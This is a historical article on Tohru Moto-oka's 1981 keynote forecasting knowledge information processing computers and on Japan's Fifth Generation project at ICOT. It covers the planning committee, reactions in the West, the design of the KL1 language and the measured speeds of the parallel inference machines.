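# Tohru Moto-oka's 1981 Keynote Forecasting Knowledge Information Processing Computers for the 1990s

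## The 1981 speech and the reasoning behind its forecast

On 19 October 1981 Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo, gave the keynote speech at the International Conference on Fifth Generation Computer Systems in Tokyo. The speech, titled "Challenge for Knowledge Information Processing Systems", forecast a new kind of computer for the 1990s, which the Japanese planners called a knowledge information processing system. It would solve problems by drawing inferences from stored knowledge, and people would communicate with it through speech, pictures and everyday language. The forecast was also a proposal, based on a study sponsored by Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). In 1982 the ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a national research effort to build what Moto-oka had described.

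The name "fifth generation" continued the habit of numbering computer generations by their components, from vacuum tubes through transistors to integrated circuits. Others had already predicted a fifth generation. *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, by the computer scientist Brian Gaines, reproduces a 1974 forecast that it would begin in 1982 and bring magnetic-bubble and holographic storage, interactive languages and convenient simulation. That forecast did not include artificial intelligence, which Moto-oka and his colleagues put at the centre of theirs.

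### The committee and the conference

Moto-oka had a background in hardware. According to *Moto-Oka Tohru*, a biography from the Information Processing Society of Japan's Computer Museum, he was born in Tokyo in 1929. In 1952, the year he graduated, he worked on an early computer called TAC. He later worked on magnetic logic devices and the numerical control of machine tools, and he became a full professor in 1967.

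From 1979 Moto-oka chaired a committee at the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body that government and industry had set up in 1967. The committee had two years to investigate "the most desirable types of computer systems" for the 1990s. As the word "desirable" suggests, the members began with what Japan ought to have and worked back to what it would take. Forecasters call this approach normative, as opposed to extrapolating from existing trends. JIPDEC published the findings in autumn 1981 as the *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (the 1981 report). Profits from bicycle racing helped pay for the report.

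MITI's electronics policy division organised the work and JIPDEC supplied the secretariat. Under a main committee of 22 sat three sub-committees:

- Systematization, the planners' word for the techniques of designing and maintaining a whole system, under Hajime Karatsu of Matsushita Communication Industry.
- Basic theory, under Kazuhiro Fuchi of the Electrotechnical Laboratory, a national laboratory.
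- Computer architecture, the internal organisation of the machine, under Hideo Aiso of Keio University.

The main committee had members from universities, government laboratories, the telephone monopoly NTT and the computer makers Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba, Mitsubishi Electric and Oki. It also included a banker and a shipbuilder. A smaller task group had ten members, five of them from the Electrotechnical Laboratory.

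Mostly the same people ran the conference. In the programme in JIPDEC (1982), Karatsu, Fuchi and Aiso speak after Moto-oka on the first afternoon, and researchers from the Electrotechnical Laboratory give all four of the next day's papers on the research plan. Speakers from the United States, Britain, France and West Germany gave invited lectures, and Moto-oka chaired the closing panel on 22 October. After he died in November 1985, his three sub-committee chairmen and MITI's Sozaburo Okamatsu contributed to a memorial issue of the project's journal, ICOT (1985).

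Moto-oka's speech was probably rather different from the printed keynote. The programme names him alone and gives him fifty minutes. *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, the proceedings he edited, credits the keynote to "T. Moto-oka et al." and subtitles it "Preliminary Report on Fifth Generation Computer Systems". It begins on page 3 and the next paper begins on page 93, which makes it about as long as the 1981 report and far too long for a fifty-minute talk.

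The printed keynote also differs in wording from the 1981 report. Gaines quotes a sentence from page 7 of the keynote, in which intelligence will improve "to match that of a human being". JIPDEC's 1981 report has the same sentence with "approach" instead of "match". One sentence isn't enough to judge how much the two texts differ elsewhere, but this change is not trivial. The forecast's detailed wording is therefore best credited to the committee and its 1981 report rather than to Moto-oka as a speaker.

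### What the new computer was supposed to do

Inference means deriving a new statement from known facts and rules. A knowledge base is a store of facts and rules that a program can reason with. Logic programming means writing a program as facts and rules, from which the computer derives answers. Three lines of Prolog, the best-known language of this kind, show all of it:

```
overheating(pump4).
needs_inspection(X) :- overheating(X).
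?- needs_inspection(X).
```

The first line is the fact that pump 4 is overheating. The second is the rule that X needs inspection if X is overheating, where ":-" means "if" and X stands for anything. The third is a query for anything that needs inspection. The computer matches the query to the left side of the rule, takes the right side as its new query, searches the facts for anything overheating, and returns pump 4. The programmer doesn't have to write a procedure for checking the pumps one by one, as they would in a conventional language. If several rules could lead to the same conclusion, the computer tries them in turn and abandons those that fail, or tries them all at once if it has many processors.

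The planners wanted to build a whole computer around this style of working. MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in 1982 to carry out the project. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* described logical inference using knowledge bases as the core function of future machines, with logic programming as the core language. In *Research and development*, ICOT's researchers went further and hoped that logic programming would become a unifying principle for computer science, covering architecture, programming style and databases.

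The committee forecast three basic functions and matched each with a part of an ordinary computer. Problem solving and inference would replace the central processor. Knowledge base management would do the job of main memory and the file system. An intelligent interface for speech, images and natural language would replace the usual input and output devices. Large and personal machines would both have all three functions, in different proportions, and would share a programming language.

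JIPDEC's 1981 report describes how such a system handles a question. A user speaks, writes or draws. The interface uses its knowledge of language or pictures to analyse the structure of the input, then uses the context of the conversation to work out the meaning. People leave things out, so the problem-solving part fills the gaps from its knowledge of the subject. It then draws inferences and produces an answer, storing anything new it has learned. Finally, it removes whatever is self-evident, and the interface turns the rest into words or pictures.

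In 1981, a person with a problem had to describe it, model it and write a program before the computer could work on it. The larger change in the forecast was that the computer would do the modelling and write the program itself.

At the closing panel, which JIPDEC transcribed, I. Toda of NTT's Yokosuka laboratory said that designing a general-purpose machine from the start was extremely difficult in a field with so little experience. He preferred to build systems for particular applications first and develop the general design from them. The committee planned test applications, including translation and question answering, but alongside a general inference machine rather than before it.

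### Needs and seeds

The committee reached its forecast by setting social "needs" against technical "seeds", meaning technologies far enough along to grow into something within the decade.

Productivity came first among the needs. Computer control and assembly lines had transformed Japanese factories, but farming, fishing, distribution and public services had hardly changed. The committee counted document processing, office management and managerial decisions among the weak areas. The need for productivity leads most directly to the machine the committee proposed, because office work consists of text, speech, drawings and judgement, and the computers of 1981 were built to calculate.

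International competition was another consideration. By the committee's figures, Japan produced about 15 per cent of its energy and about 0.3 per cent of its oil. It did have an educated workforce, so the planners wanted to cultivate information as "a new resource comparable to food and energy". They also wanted to stop following other countries. Okamatsu told the closing panel that government policy on information technology had until then been to catch up, developing things after foreigners had announced them.

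The committee treated energy as a separate need. It proposed simulators for developing new energy sources, better control of consumption, computer-aided design, and networks that would reduce travel. Much of this is numerical work that a faster conventional computer could have done, so it is a weak reason to build a machine for inference.

The last need was to cope with an ageing society. The committee expected people aged 65 and over to make up 12 per cent of the population in 1990, with higher medical costs and a relatively smaller workforce. It wanted medical information systems, lifelong education by computer and arrangements for working at home.

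Gaines suspected a commercial motive behind the forecast. He argued that chip makers were heading for a surplus that only consumers could absorb, and that consumers would not buy computers that took technical skill to use. He thought speech, pictures and stored expertise would open that market. This is his own reconstruction, and the committee's list of needs does not include a surplus of chips. But it fits the committee's remark that the new chip technology was suited to mass production and called for extensive use of each design.

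Denser chips came first among the seeds. The committee expected that within a few years a processor of about 100,000 gates, then the size of a large computer, would fit on one chip. In existing designs, engineers had kept hardware simple because it was expensive and left everything else to software, which had grown to cost more than the hardware. In a Japanese-language text on the same problem, JIPDEC passed on an estimate that software would make up 80 to 90 per cent of system cost by 1985. If hardware was now cheap, it could take over some of software's work.

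The speed of light limits how fast a single component can run, so further gains had to come from many processors working in parallel. The committee favoured dataflow machines, in which an operation starts as soon as its inputs arrive rather than at a fixed place in a sequence. Inference seemed well suited to these machines because many of its steps can run at the same time.

Communications would link the machines, first within a building and then through a national or worldwide network that made "correct and precise information readily available anywhere". The committee drew on software research for modular programs, automatic program checking and, in part, automatic program writing. It admitted that fully automatic rewriting of old programs for new machines was impossible for the time being.

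The committee judged two faster kinds of device, Josephson junctions and gallium arsenide chips, not ripe enough for the programme because building computers on them would take too many years. It concluded from needs and seeds together that "it is quite natural to hope" for a leap in computer technology in about ten years. This forecast is a judgement, and the passage gives no trend line or probability to support the date.

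### The premise about computer performance

The forecast depended most on artificial intelligence, and the committee knew that the field's record was mixed. Researchers had once thought machine translation would be easy to achieve, and work on it had declined when it proved too difficult. Even so, the committee believed that understanding natural language and structuring knowledge were now nearly achievable. Systems in 1981 were limited to "small vocabularies and narrow subjects", and nobody had yet studied the problems that practical use would bring.

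JIPDEC's 1981 report gives three reasons for this. Researchers tended to be satisfied once they had solved a problem in principle. Computers built for arithmetic had almost no functions for inference, so large experiments took too long to be practical. Preparing the necessary data and programs also took a great deal of labour. The committee considered "the insufficiency of computer performance" the "most detrimental" of the three. It concluded that the project should build a computer suited to artificial intelligence early on and give it to the researchers, whose progress would feed back into the later machines. The committee applied the same reasoning to the recognition of speech and images.

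That ranking is the programme's central assumption, and the evidence for it is thin. By the committee's figure, an ordinary computer needed between 100 and 1,000 instructions to make a single inference. This shows that existing machines were slow at inference, but not that their slowness kept the vocabularies small. The passage cites no case in which a faster computer had widened one. Faster machines would also do little to reduce the labour of preparing knowledge.

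C. Read, a panellist and director of a research organisation owned by the major British banks, told the closing session that the work of organising information for expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's knowledge) had to start at once. Otherwise, he warned, "we have the technical tools and no organised information to work on".

### Prototypes in 1990, wide use in the 1990s

The committee planned for research to pass through initial, intermediate and final stages, with a review of the targets between them, and to end with prototypes in "the target year of 1990". It predicted that fifth generation computers would be "in wide use" during the 1990s, as central tools in industry, government, education and daily life. It also expected that decade to bring robots with senses and intelligence approaching those of people.

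Even the first date was not quite firm. Okamatsu described to the panel a ten-year project in phases of three, four and three years, with its first full budget in the fiscal year starting in April 1982. Counted from then, the project would end in the spring of 1992.

Toda estimated that turning the results of basic research into products would take more than ten times the effort of the research itself. By that estimate, if a prototype was finished in 1990, most of the work would remain for the 1990s, when the committee expected the machines to be in wide use.

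Moto-oka's closing remarks were closer to the first date than to the second. He told the conference, admitting that he was exaggerating a little, that "this project aims to be the space shuttle of the knowledge world". He believed the shuttle's planners had meant it to carry experiments and to prove that venturing into the unknown could be economically viable.

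## From the speech to ICOT, and the reaction abroad

Moto-oka's committee planned an organisation as well as a computer. Its members saw the project as a trial of how Japan should run advanced research and hoped the people running later national projects would learn from it. In the last pages of JIPDEC's 1981 report, they described the arrangements they wanted.

### The organisation the committee wanted

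An impartial central body would represent government, industry and universities. It would plan the project, do the basic technical research and write a specification for each topic. Manufacturers, laboratories and universities would then do most of the work under its supervision. The central body would have some permanent staff and others on loan from the three sectors, and a small core group would stay for the whole project. The committee also wanted the basic ideas written down, so that a new leader could not drop them without showing a clear error.

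Research would run in periods of three to four years, each with its own targets and an evaluation. In the early years, several techniques for the same job would compete. For example, the committee had six candidate designs for the new machines and expected to cut them to three, then to one or two. It thought discovering early that an approach failed was as important as a success.

The committee was more guarded about foreign participation. It wanted to invite talented researchers from all countries, work with foreign groups on machine translation, and use publicity to prevent misconceptions abroad. But it thought making the project international would be difficult "for a number of reasons", which it did not list. It preferred a national project that Japan was free to direct, and it expected the research to give the country "a means of bargaining power". Foreign readers could take these plans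 as either an invitation or a challenge.

### ICOT under Fuchi

JIPDEC later wrote that the government rated the study highly and decided in 1982 to establish ICOT. It gives the length of the study as three years from 1979, one more than the 1981 report, and the extra year presumably includes the conference. Gaines dates the start of the project itself to April 1982.

Kazuhiro Fuchi moved from the Electrotechnical Laboratory to direct ICOT's research centre, and Moto-oka chaired its Main Committee, which decided policy. Aiso and Fuchi still ran the sub-committees on architecture and theory, and Karatsu now ran one on social needs. The people who had written the plan were therefore also in charge of carrying it out. Moto-oka continued to promote the project, and with Masaru Kitsuregawa he wrote *The Fifth Generation Computer: the Japanese Challenge*, which came out in English in 1985. He died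 that November, when the project had completed only its first three-year stage.

ICOT had most of the features the committee had asked for. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described it in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) as independent, with about 40 engineers on loan for three years. Gaines also gives the number as 40 and says the engineers came from industry. The universities contributed mainly through linked projects of their own. By the start of the final stage, ICOT had more than 100 researchers, including some from national laboratories and the telephone companies.

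The loans lasted three years, about the length of one stage, so companies regularly got back people with new skills, but ICOT had to train their replacements. The core group was therefore important, and Fuchi gave it continuity.

Foreigners disagreed about how open ICOT was. In an earlier draft of his review (1983), McCarthy called it hospitable to visiting scientists and mentioned its open conferences and a journal in English. J. Marshall Unger, a linguist at the University of Hawaii, complained in 1987 that ICOT rarely published its results or presented them at conferences. Harold Somers, a British specialist in machine translation who had recently spent 15 months in Japanese laboratories, disagreed in his review of Unger's book, *The Fifth Generation Fallacy*. He blamed the researchers' weak English and said there was "a mine of information" for anyone who could read Japanese.

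Well before the project finished, some people admired it as an experiment in organisation. Unger quotes an observer who thought it had already succeeded in getting bureaucrats, academics and large companies to cooperate, regardless of how the computers turned out.

### What the project cost

The government paid for the research. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) describes publicly funded basic research as the project's primary objective. A 1993 report by Ishikawa gives total funding as ¥54.15 billion, while *Research consortia as a vehicle for basic research* (Odagiri and colleagues, 1997) gives just under ¥57 billion.

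The two totals probably differ because they cover different years. MITI had announced a ten-year project, but Uchida's *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project* (1994) describes an eleven-year project with a two-year follow-on. Counting from April 1982, the eleven years end in March 1993 and the follow-on ends in March 1995, when Nakamura and Shibuya say the project was complete. Ishikawa's total would then cover the first eleven years, and the larger total all thirteen.

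The amounts fit this explanation. The main project cost an average of about ¥4.9 billion a year. The difference between the totals leaves about ¥1.4 billion a year for the follow-on, a smaller effort that included new software to run the project's programs on ordinary Unix computers.

### Alarm and doubt, 1982–1984

Western observers had reason to take a MITI plan seriously, since many of them believed that the ministry's collaborative research schemes had helped Japan's computer and chip industries develop so fast (Ray 1993). Gaines thought the plan's content was also a shock, because Japan had suddenly given artificial intelligence a status it lacked in the West.

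Some of the alarm was over another project that MITI was funding, the National Superspeed Computer Project. This eight-year programme began in January 1982 and aimed to build a machine capable of 10 billion arithmetic operations a second. It directly threatened American supercomputer makers. Gaines complained that much of the press had treated the two projects as one.

Specialists in logic programming, the subject at the centre of the plan, were among the first to write about it. *A view of the fifth generation and its impact* (1982), by David Warren, who wrote an early Prolog compiler, appeared in *AI Magazine* that December. It gives his personal view of the project and its significance, and discusses the reactions to it. The same issue, *Vol. 3 No. 4* (1982), has a paper on checking expert systems by Motoi Suwa and two American co-authors. Suwa had been an observer on Fuchi's theory sub-committee,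 so the planners' circle already had working contacts with American researchers.

Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist, visited ICOT and published a trip report in 1983. He expected the project to raise Japan's prestige and to "refute accusations that Japan is only exploiting knowledge imported from abroad" (quoted in Shapiro 1992, *Report*). He therefore saw original research as one of its aims. McCarthy saw the same motive, and added that many Japanese themselves thought their industry had relied too much on foreign science.

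*The Fifth Generation* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, did more than any other book to spread the alarm. Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems at Stanford University, had given an invited lecture at the 1981 conference. He knew the plan at first hand, but he also had a professional interest in its success because it relied on his own field. He and McCorduck wanted the United States to organise a response. Their article of the same title in the magazine *Creative Computing* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984) begins with Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* and treats knowledge as a source of national power.

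The message quickly reached the trade press. In *Artificial intelligence*, an article in *Mini-Micro Systems*, Roberts (1983) wrote that the field was attracting more public attention than ever, largely because of the Japanese project.

McCarthy was less impressed, objecting that some of the goals depended on scientific advances that "cannot be scheduled". This is a strong objection to the 1981 plan, which set dates for its language and reasoning targets although nobody yet knew how to reach them. Periodic reviews can lead researchers to drop a failing approach, but they don't ensure that anyone will find one that works.

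Other critics doubted that the Japanese project mattered so much. The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden expected solid progress in several areas of artificial intelligence within ten years. She pointed out in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (1983) that researchers in various countries were already working on each area, so progress did not depend on Japan. Gaines recalled that artificial intelligence had been oversold in the 1960s and had suffered a backlash in the 1970s, and asked whether this was about to happen again.

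The harshest review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book, by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in The New York Review of Books, criticized its politics. Weizenbaum compared a passage warning intellectuals to come to terms with the computer to the demands that dictatorships make of intellectuals, which he called *Gleichschaltung*, German for "bringing into line". He objected to the future the book described, and his objection did not depend on whether ICOT built its machines.

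### Programmes in Britain, Europe and the United States

Four large research programmes began in the West within about three years of Moto-oka's speech. The evidence that they were responses to Japan is much stronger for some than for others.

Among the reactions abroad, Britain's Alvey Programme has the clearest connection to the Tokyo conference. A British delegation attended, and in 1982 the government asked a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom to propose a national research programme in information technology. Gaines cites a British government publication of that year as evidence that Western research was changing direction to match Japan's. In a longer report, Ray (1993) presents Alvey as a case study of a European response to the Fifth Generation project.

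In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, the British computer scientist Philip Treleaven recalled that before the conference European companies and universities had very little contact, even within one country. Companies often knew little about new ideas, he said, and universities did very pure research. He thought the project's main effect outside Japan was to change how governments organised such research. ICOT therefore influenced Alvey partly through its example of how to organise research, apart from any faith in logic programming.

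ESPRIT, the European Community's programme, began in 1984 and paid for joint research across borders. Treleaven remembered almost no cross-border research contact before 1981. The European commissioner Étienne Davignon had begun talks with the large European electronics companies, which were losing ground to American as well as Japanese competitors, before the Tokyo conference, so the Japanese plan cannot have been the origin of ESPRIT. The Fifth Generation announcement probably made it easier to persuade governments to pay.

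In the United States, computer and chip companies founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in 1982, at the urging of William Norris of Control Data. MCC pooled researchers from rival firms, as Japanese companies had done for memory chips before ICOT existed. It was therefore influenced more by MITI's consortia in general than by Moto-oka's forecast. Norris also wanted to share the cost of research that few American companies could afford alone.

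The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, published the plan for its Strategic Computing Initiative in October 1983. The plan's subtitle includes "New-Generation Computing Technology", which is close to ICOT's English name, and like ICOT's, the programme combined artificial intelligence with parallel computers. However, the planned demonstrations were military: a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. DARPA had also funded artificial intelligence since the 1960s. Japanese competition was a useful argument for a bigger budget, but it does not explain what the agency chose to build.

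### Unger and the Japanese writing system

*The Fifth Generation Fallacy* (Unger, 1987) argued that the real purpose of the Fifth Generation project was to let people use kanji freely on computers. Kanji are the Chinese characters that written Japanese mixes with phonetic signs called kana, and the government at that time listed 1,945 of them for common use. Unger believed that kanji made Japanese offices inefficient and that the government preferred an expensive technical solution to changing the writing system.

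The main difficulty was input. In an earlier article, *Japanese Orthography in the Computer Age* (1984), Unger accepted that computers could store and print kanji, at some extra cost, but he found no method of entering them that was nearly as efficient as touch typing. The usual method was to type the sound of a word and let the computer convert it. A typist who enters *hashi*, for instance, may mean a bridge, chopsticks or an edge, each written with a different character.

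In *Reviews (I)* (1988), William Hannas explains why Unger expected the project to fail. Choosing the right character depends on what the writer means, and Unger did not believe that adding more rules would ever let a computer understand this. He predicted "interesting but limited results" from the artificial intelligence research and certain failure on kanji. He proposed using the roman alphabet wherever a computer task did not need kanji. In chapter 3 of *The Fifth Generation Fallacy*, he argues that this would cost almost nothing in hardware and that Japanese speakers could learn it in a few hours.

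Hannas's criticisms were mostly about literacy in Japan, and he thought Unger's main thesis survived them. But he noted that the project's leaders had never stated the goal in Unger's terms and that Unger had inferred it from their remarks and priorities. He also thought most of the problems Unger described were expensive inconveniences rather than proof that computers could not handle kanji. In his rejoinder, published with the review, Unger mostly defended what he had written about literacy and the nature of the characters.

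Somers called the claim about the project's purpose "quite preposterous", and his verdict was "not proven". He pointed out that much of the research, including the work on vision, speech and knowledge representation, had little or nothing to do with kanji. Unger had quoted Japanese planners who wanted computers that anyone could use, but none of the quotations explicitly mentions kanji. Somers also thought Unger's own evidence showed that ordinary word processors were already overcoming the problem.

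The 1981 report gives Unger some support. The committee wanted four kinds of office system, and the first it named was one that could process Japanese naturally. The others were systems for speech, images and other non-numerical data; expert systems; and databases to support decisions. Kanji was clearly one of the planners' concerns, but this list is poor evidence that it was the hidden purpose of the whole project.

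Unger returned to the subject twenty years later. In a 2007 letter to The Japan Times, *Romaji could ease the problem*, he urged people who wrote Japanese web pages to add text in roman letters to help search engines. He remarked that most computer users in Japan already typed in roman letters. Their computers converted the letters into kana and kanji, and the user picked the right form when the sound was ambiguous. Unger was right that people would readily learn to type in roman letters, but they did not have to give up kanji to do it, and the conversion ran on ordinary computers.

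## The inference machine: targets, construction and measured speed

The committee had blamed slow computers for the narrowness of artificial intelligence, so it set exact speed targets. It measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS), counting each step of a syllogism as one inference.

### The 1981 targets

JIPDEC's 1981 report rated existing machines at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS and set a final target of 100 million to 1 billion. The committee estimated that each inference takes 100 to 1,000 instructions, so the target equals 10 billion to 1 trillion instructions a second. The gain would be between 1,000 times (from 100,000 to 100 million LIPS) and 100,000 times (from 10,000 to 1 billion).

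The committee's other hardware targets don't quite fit these numbers. It wanted dataflow machines at the core of its large computers, with 1,000 to 10,000 processors and a combined speed of 1 to 10 billion instructions a second. Only the highest speed in that range reaches the lowest speed needed for the inference target. Either the committee expected special circuits to reduce an inference to well below 100 instructions, or it set the two targets separately without reconciling them.

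The target for the knowledge base was 20,000 rules and 100 million items of data, and the computer had to find what an inference needed within several seconds. At 1,000 bytes an item, the data would take up 100 GB. An IBM 3380 disk cabinet, new in 1980, stored about 2.5 GB, so forty of them would have held all the data. Storage was therefore largely a matter of money, but the rules were harder because people would have to write them. As a first step, ICOT built a relational database machine called DELTA, according to *Research and development*. The database system it carried forward at the end was Kappa, a program that ran on the inference machines, according to Chikayama's *Parallel Basic Software* (1994).

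The committee also expected chips with about ten million transistors around 1990, and it wanted a complete processor on a single chip. The forecast was good for memory chips. By 1990 manufacturers were selling 4-megabit chips, which had more than four million transistors, and 16-megabit chips followed soon afterwards. Processors fell much further short of the forecast. Intel's 486 of 1989 had about 1.2 million transistors and its Pentium of 1993 had 3.1 million, and commercial processors passed ten million only in the second half of the decade. The processor chip in one of ICOT's own machines of 1992 had 384,000 transistors.

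### The Prolog workstations

ICOT's researchers first needed computers on which to write their software, so they designed the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), a single-user workstation whose hardware ran a version of Prolog called KL0. While ICOT was still building it, Nishikawa, Yokota and colleagues estimated its speed at 20,000 to 30,000 LIPS. The machine finished in December 1983 reached 35,000 LIPS, according to Ueda's 2018 lecture *言語をつくる* ("Making languages"). This was slightly faster than estimated but well below the 100,000 to 1 million LIPS that the committee had wanted from a personal logic machine.

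PSI-II, finished three years later, met that target by reaching 330,000 LIPS. It used a Prolog instruction set designed by David Warren, the compiler writer who had reviewed the project in 1982. With a 6.67 MHz clock, it took about 20 clock cycles per inference. The 1981 estimate of 100 to 1,000 instructions was therefore too pessimistic, at least for specialized hardware running the simple programs usually used to measure LIPS.

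ICOT made about 100 of the first PSI workstations and 300 of the second. They gave its staff a common system to program, which was their main purpose. But each had only one processor, and the large target depended on hundreds working together.

### From Prolog to KL1

ICOT called its basic programming languages "kernel languages". Each was meant to be the layer between the hardware and all other software. KL0 was sequential, KL1 would be parallel, and a planned KL2 would represent knowledge. In April 1983 a group under Koichi Furukawa began to design KL1, which had to be general-purpose and suitable for both parallel algorithms and a whole operating system.

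Prolog was a poor fit for writing an operating system, which consists of many processes that run indefinitely and exchange messages, whereas a Prolog program searches for an answer and stops. Ehud Shapiro had already devised a possible replacement, Concurrent Prolog, during a visit to ICOT in 1982. The following October, ICOT invited him back to Tokyo with Keith Clark and Steve Gregory, the British designers of a similar language called Parlog. Ueda recalls Shapiro's comment on the draft requirements for KL1: "Too many good features." The group then looked instead for the smallest set of features that would turn logic programming into a useful concurrent language.

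By February 1984, Concurrent Prolog was the working choice as the basis for KL1. That December, Kazunori Ueda designed a simpler language. *Guarded Horn Clauses* (Ueda, 1985) presented it as a parallel logic language that adds only one construct, called a guard, to ordinary rules. Ueda wrote the first working version in a day and a half by adapting a Concurrent Prolog compiler. The hardware designers liked the language's simplicity, and ICOT made it the new basis for KL1 in early 1985.

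Processes in this language communicate through shared variables. If a process has a rule that applies only when the shared variable X is "ok", and X has no value yet, the process waits. It continues when another process sets X to "ok". No process can change X afterwards, so the programmer does not have to prevent two processors from overwriting each other's data. The waiting is a form of dataflow, which the 1981 committee had wanted to build into the hardware but ICOT put into the language instead.

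### Committed choice

KL1 lost something important that Prolog had. Suppose a program has two rules for finding the cause of a noise in a pump:

```
cause(noise, C) :- worn_bearing(C).
cause(noise, C) :- air_in_pump(C).
```

Prolog tries the rules in turn, undoing its work when one fails, and it can go back after a success to look for more answers. The programmer doesn't have to write this search. That made Prolog attractive for artificial intelligence, where programmers often can't know in advance which line of reasoning will work.

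In KL1 the same rules have a guard, which stands between the ":-" and a vertical bar:

```
cause(noise, C) :- true | worn_bearing(C).
cause(noise, C) :- true | air_in_pump(C).
```

The computer tests the guards, keeps the first rule whose guard succeeds and permanently abandons the others. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the language, calls this committed choice. Both guards here are "true", so the computer may keep either rule. If it keeps the first and the bearing is sound, the query fails, even if there is air in the pump. KL1 is based on the "flat" version of Ueda's language, according to ICOT's page on a *Portable KL1 processing system*. The check for a worn bearing cannot go in the guard, because a flat guard may contain only simple built-in tests, such as comparing two numbers.

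ICOT had good reasons to accept this. Going back is difficult when hundreds of processors are working, because one may already have sent a provisional result to the others. An operating system can't go back once it has printed a page. Committed choice also made programs run faster, since the computer did not need to keep records for undoing its work.

The loss of automatic search made knowledge-based programs harder to write. In 1986 Ueda published a way to program searches in his language, but programmers now had to construct what the machine would otherwise have provided. Chikayama, who worked on KL1 at ICOT, acknowledged that giving up automatic search "made the language level lower than Prolog". ICOT partly filled the gap with MGTP, a theorem prover written in KL1. The word "kernel" had suggested that Prolog's search might return in a later layer, but according to *Fifty Years of Prolog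 and Beyond* the basic character of KL1 stayed the same until the project ended.

The use of KL1 also changed what the speed figures meant. An inference in KL1 is a "reduction", in which the computer replaces one goal with the right-hand side of the rule it has committed to, so ICOT gave some of its results in reductions per second. In 1981 an inference had meant a step in solving a problem, and the system that took the steps also did the search. A machine running at a million LIPS in KL1 did less problem solving than one running at a million LIPS in Prolog.

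### The parallel machines and their speed

The first large parallel computer, Multi-PSI, connected 64 PSI-II processors in a grid in 1988. According to ICOT's description of *Multi-PSI*, its engineers had to develop only the network controller from scratch. The machine reached 5 million LIPS in KL1, or about 78,000 per processor. The same processor ran at 330,000 LIPS in KL0, so the parallel language initially reduced its speed by roughly three quarters.

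Multi-PSI still served its main purpose of letting programmers write parallel software before the final hardware existed. They wrote the first version of its operating system, PIMOS, in half a year. That version had 44,000 lines, all in KL1, and PIMOS later grew to 200,000. This is good evidence that KL1 was practical for systems programming, for which Prolog was poorly suited.

For the final stage, ICOT commissioned five models of parallel inference machine, or PIM, to compare different designs. In the largest, PIM/p, groups of eight processors shared a memory, and a network connected the groups. PIM/m arranged its processors in a grid like Multi-PSI's. ICOT demonstrated its results at a conference in Tokyo in June 1992.

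| Machine | Year | Processors | Language | Reported speed (LIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 1983 | 1 | KL0 | 35,000 |
| PSI-II | 1986 | 1 | KL0 | 330,000 |
| Multi-PSI | 1988 | 64 | KL1 | 5 million |
| PIM/m | 1992 | 256 | KL1 | 128–200 million |
| PIM/p | 1992 | 512 | KL1 | about 250 million |

The PIM/p figure comes from an ICOT information sheet, *What is PIM?*, which lists the test program as "append". This program joins two lists by copying the first one item by item. Every step is the same small inference, with no search and hardly any waiting. The sheet gives 300,000 to 600,000 reductions a second for one processor and derives the full machine's total from that. Dividing 250 million by 512 gives 488,000, near the middle of the range. The total is therefore a peak figure, the speed of one processor multiplied by 512, and excludes the time processors spend communicating.

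Published figures for PIM/m vary more. The lower one, 128 million, comes to 500,000 per processor, which is within the range given on the information sheet. The 200 million in Ueda's lecture would require 780,000 per processor, which is above that range.

Sustained speed in real programs must have been lower, by an amount that would depend on the program. Chikayama reported that communication between processors was slow even with special hardware, so programmers had to think about where their data was, but that for many problems they could keep it close by without losing much parallelism. In *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines*, Kumon and Hatazawa (1994) tested programs other than append, including "life", a simulation of cells on a grid, which behaved quite differently from append. They also measured how well a group of processors shared out its work and how fast messages passed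 between groups. Those are the right things to test, but the programs were still small.

Another ICOT document, *Achievements of the FGCS Project*, claims the world's most powerful symbol processing, "using about 1,000 processors in total". That total covers all five models, and no single machine had more than 512 processors. ICOT therefore did not quite reach the 1,000 to 10,000 processors that the committee had planned for its dataflow machine.

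*Report on ICOT* (Stickel 1992), an evaluation by the American theorem-proving specialist Mark Stickel, credits ICOT with reaching the goal of 100 million LIPS. That is right for peak speed, which was 250 million LIPS, or 2,500 to 25,000 times the speed the committee had given for existing machines. But the peak was only a quarter of the upper target of 1 billion LIPS, and the inferences no longer included Prolog's search.

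The committee greatly overestimated how many ordinary instructions an inference would take. ICOT equated 250 million reductions with 3.6 billion instructions, or about 14 instructions per reduction. PIM/p therefore passed the lower target for inferences while running at about a third of the lowest instruction rate implied by the committee's 1981 conversion.

### How ordinary computers caught up

Stickel thought in 1992 that ICOT's special processors still ran KL1 faster than standard ones did, but he did not expect this to last. He argued that a special processor is expensive because its makers have to recover the development cost from few customers. The makers of a mass-market processor can spend their much larger revenue on improving it, until it handles even work it is poorly suited to as well as the special one does. Stickel blamed the machines' lack of commercial appeal on the decision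 to use special processors. Lisp machines, built in the United States for another artificial intelligence language, had already lost their market in this way.

ICOT soon ran an experiment relevant to this argument. In the two-year follow-on project, its staff wrote KLIC, which translates KL1 into C so that it can run on ordinary Unix computers. They also ported the sequential part of KLIC to PIM/p, which let them compare it with the original KL1 implementation on the same processor. The original used the special hardware, while KLIC used only the simple instructions that a C compiler produces. On average the two ran at about the same speed.

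Chikayama called this unexpected and suggested several reasons. The original version did extra work to be ready for parallel processing, which KLIC's sequential part did not, so the comparison was not entirely fair. But the original also reclaimed unused memory by a method whose overhead outweighed its benefit, and it used 64 bits for each pointer where KLIC used 32, which filled the processor's fast memory sooner. KLIC was much slower when a process had to wait for data, but few programs did this often. The experiment suggests that by the end, the special features of each processor contributed little to running KL1. It does not test the special network, which was probably the more valuable part of the machine.

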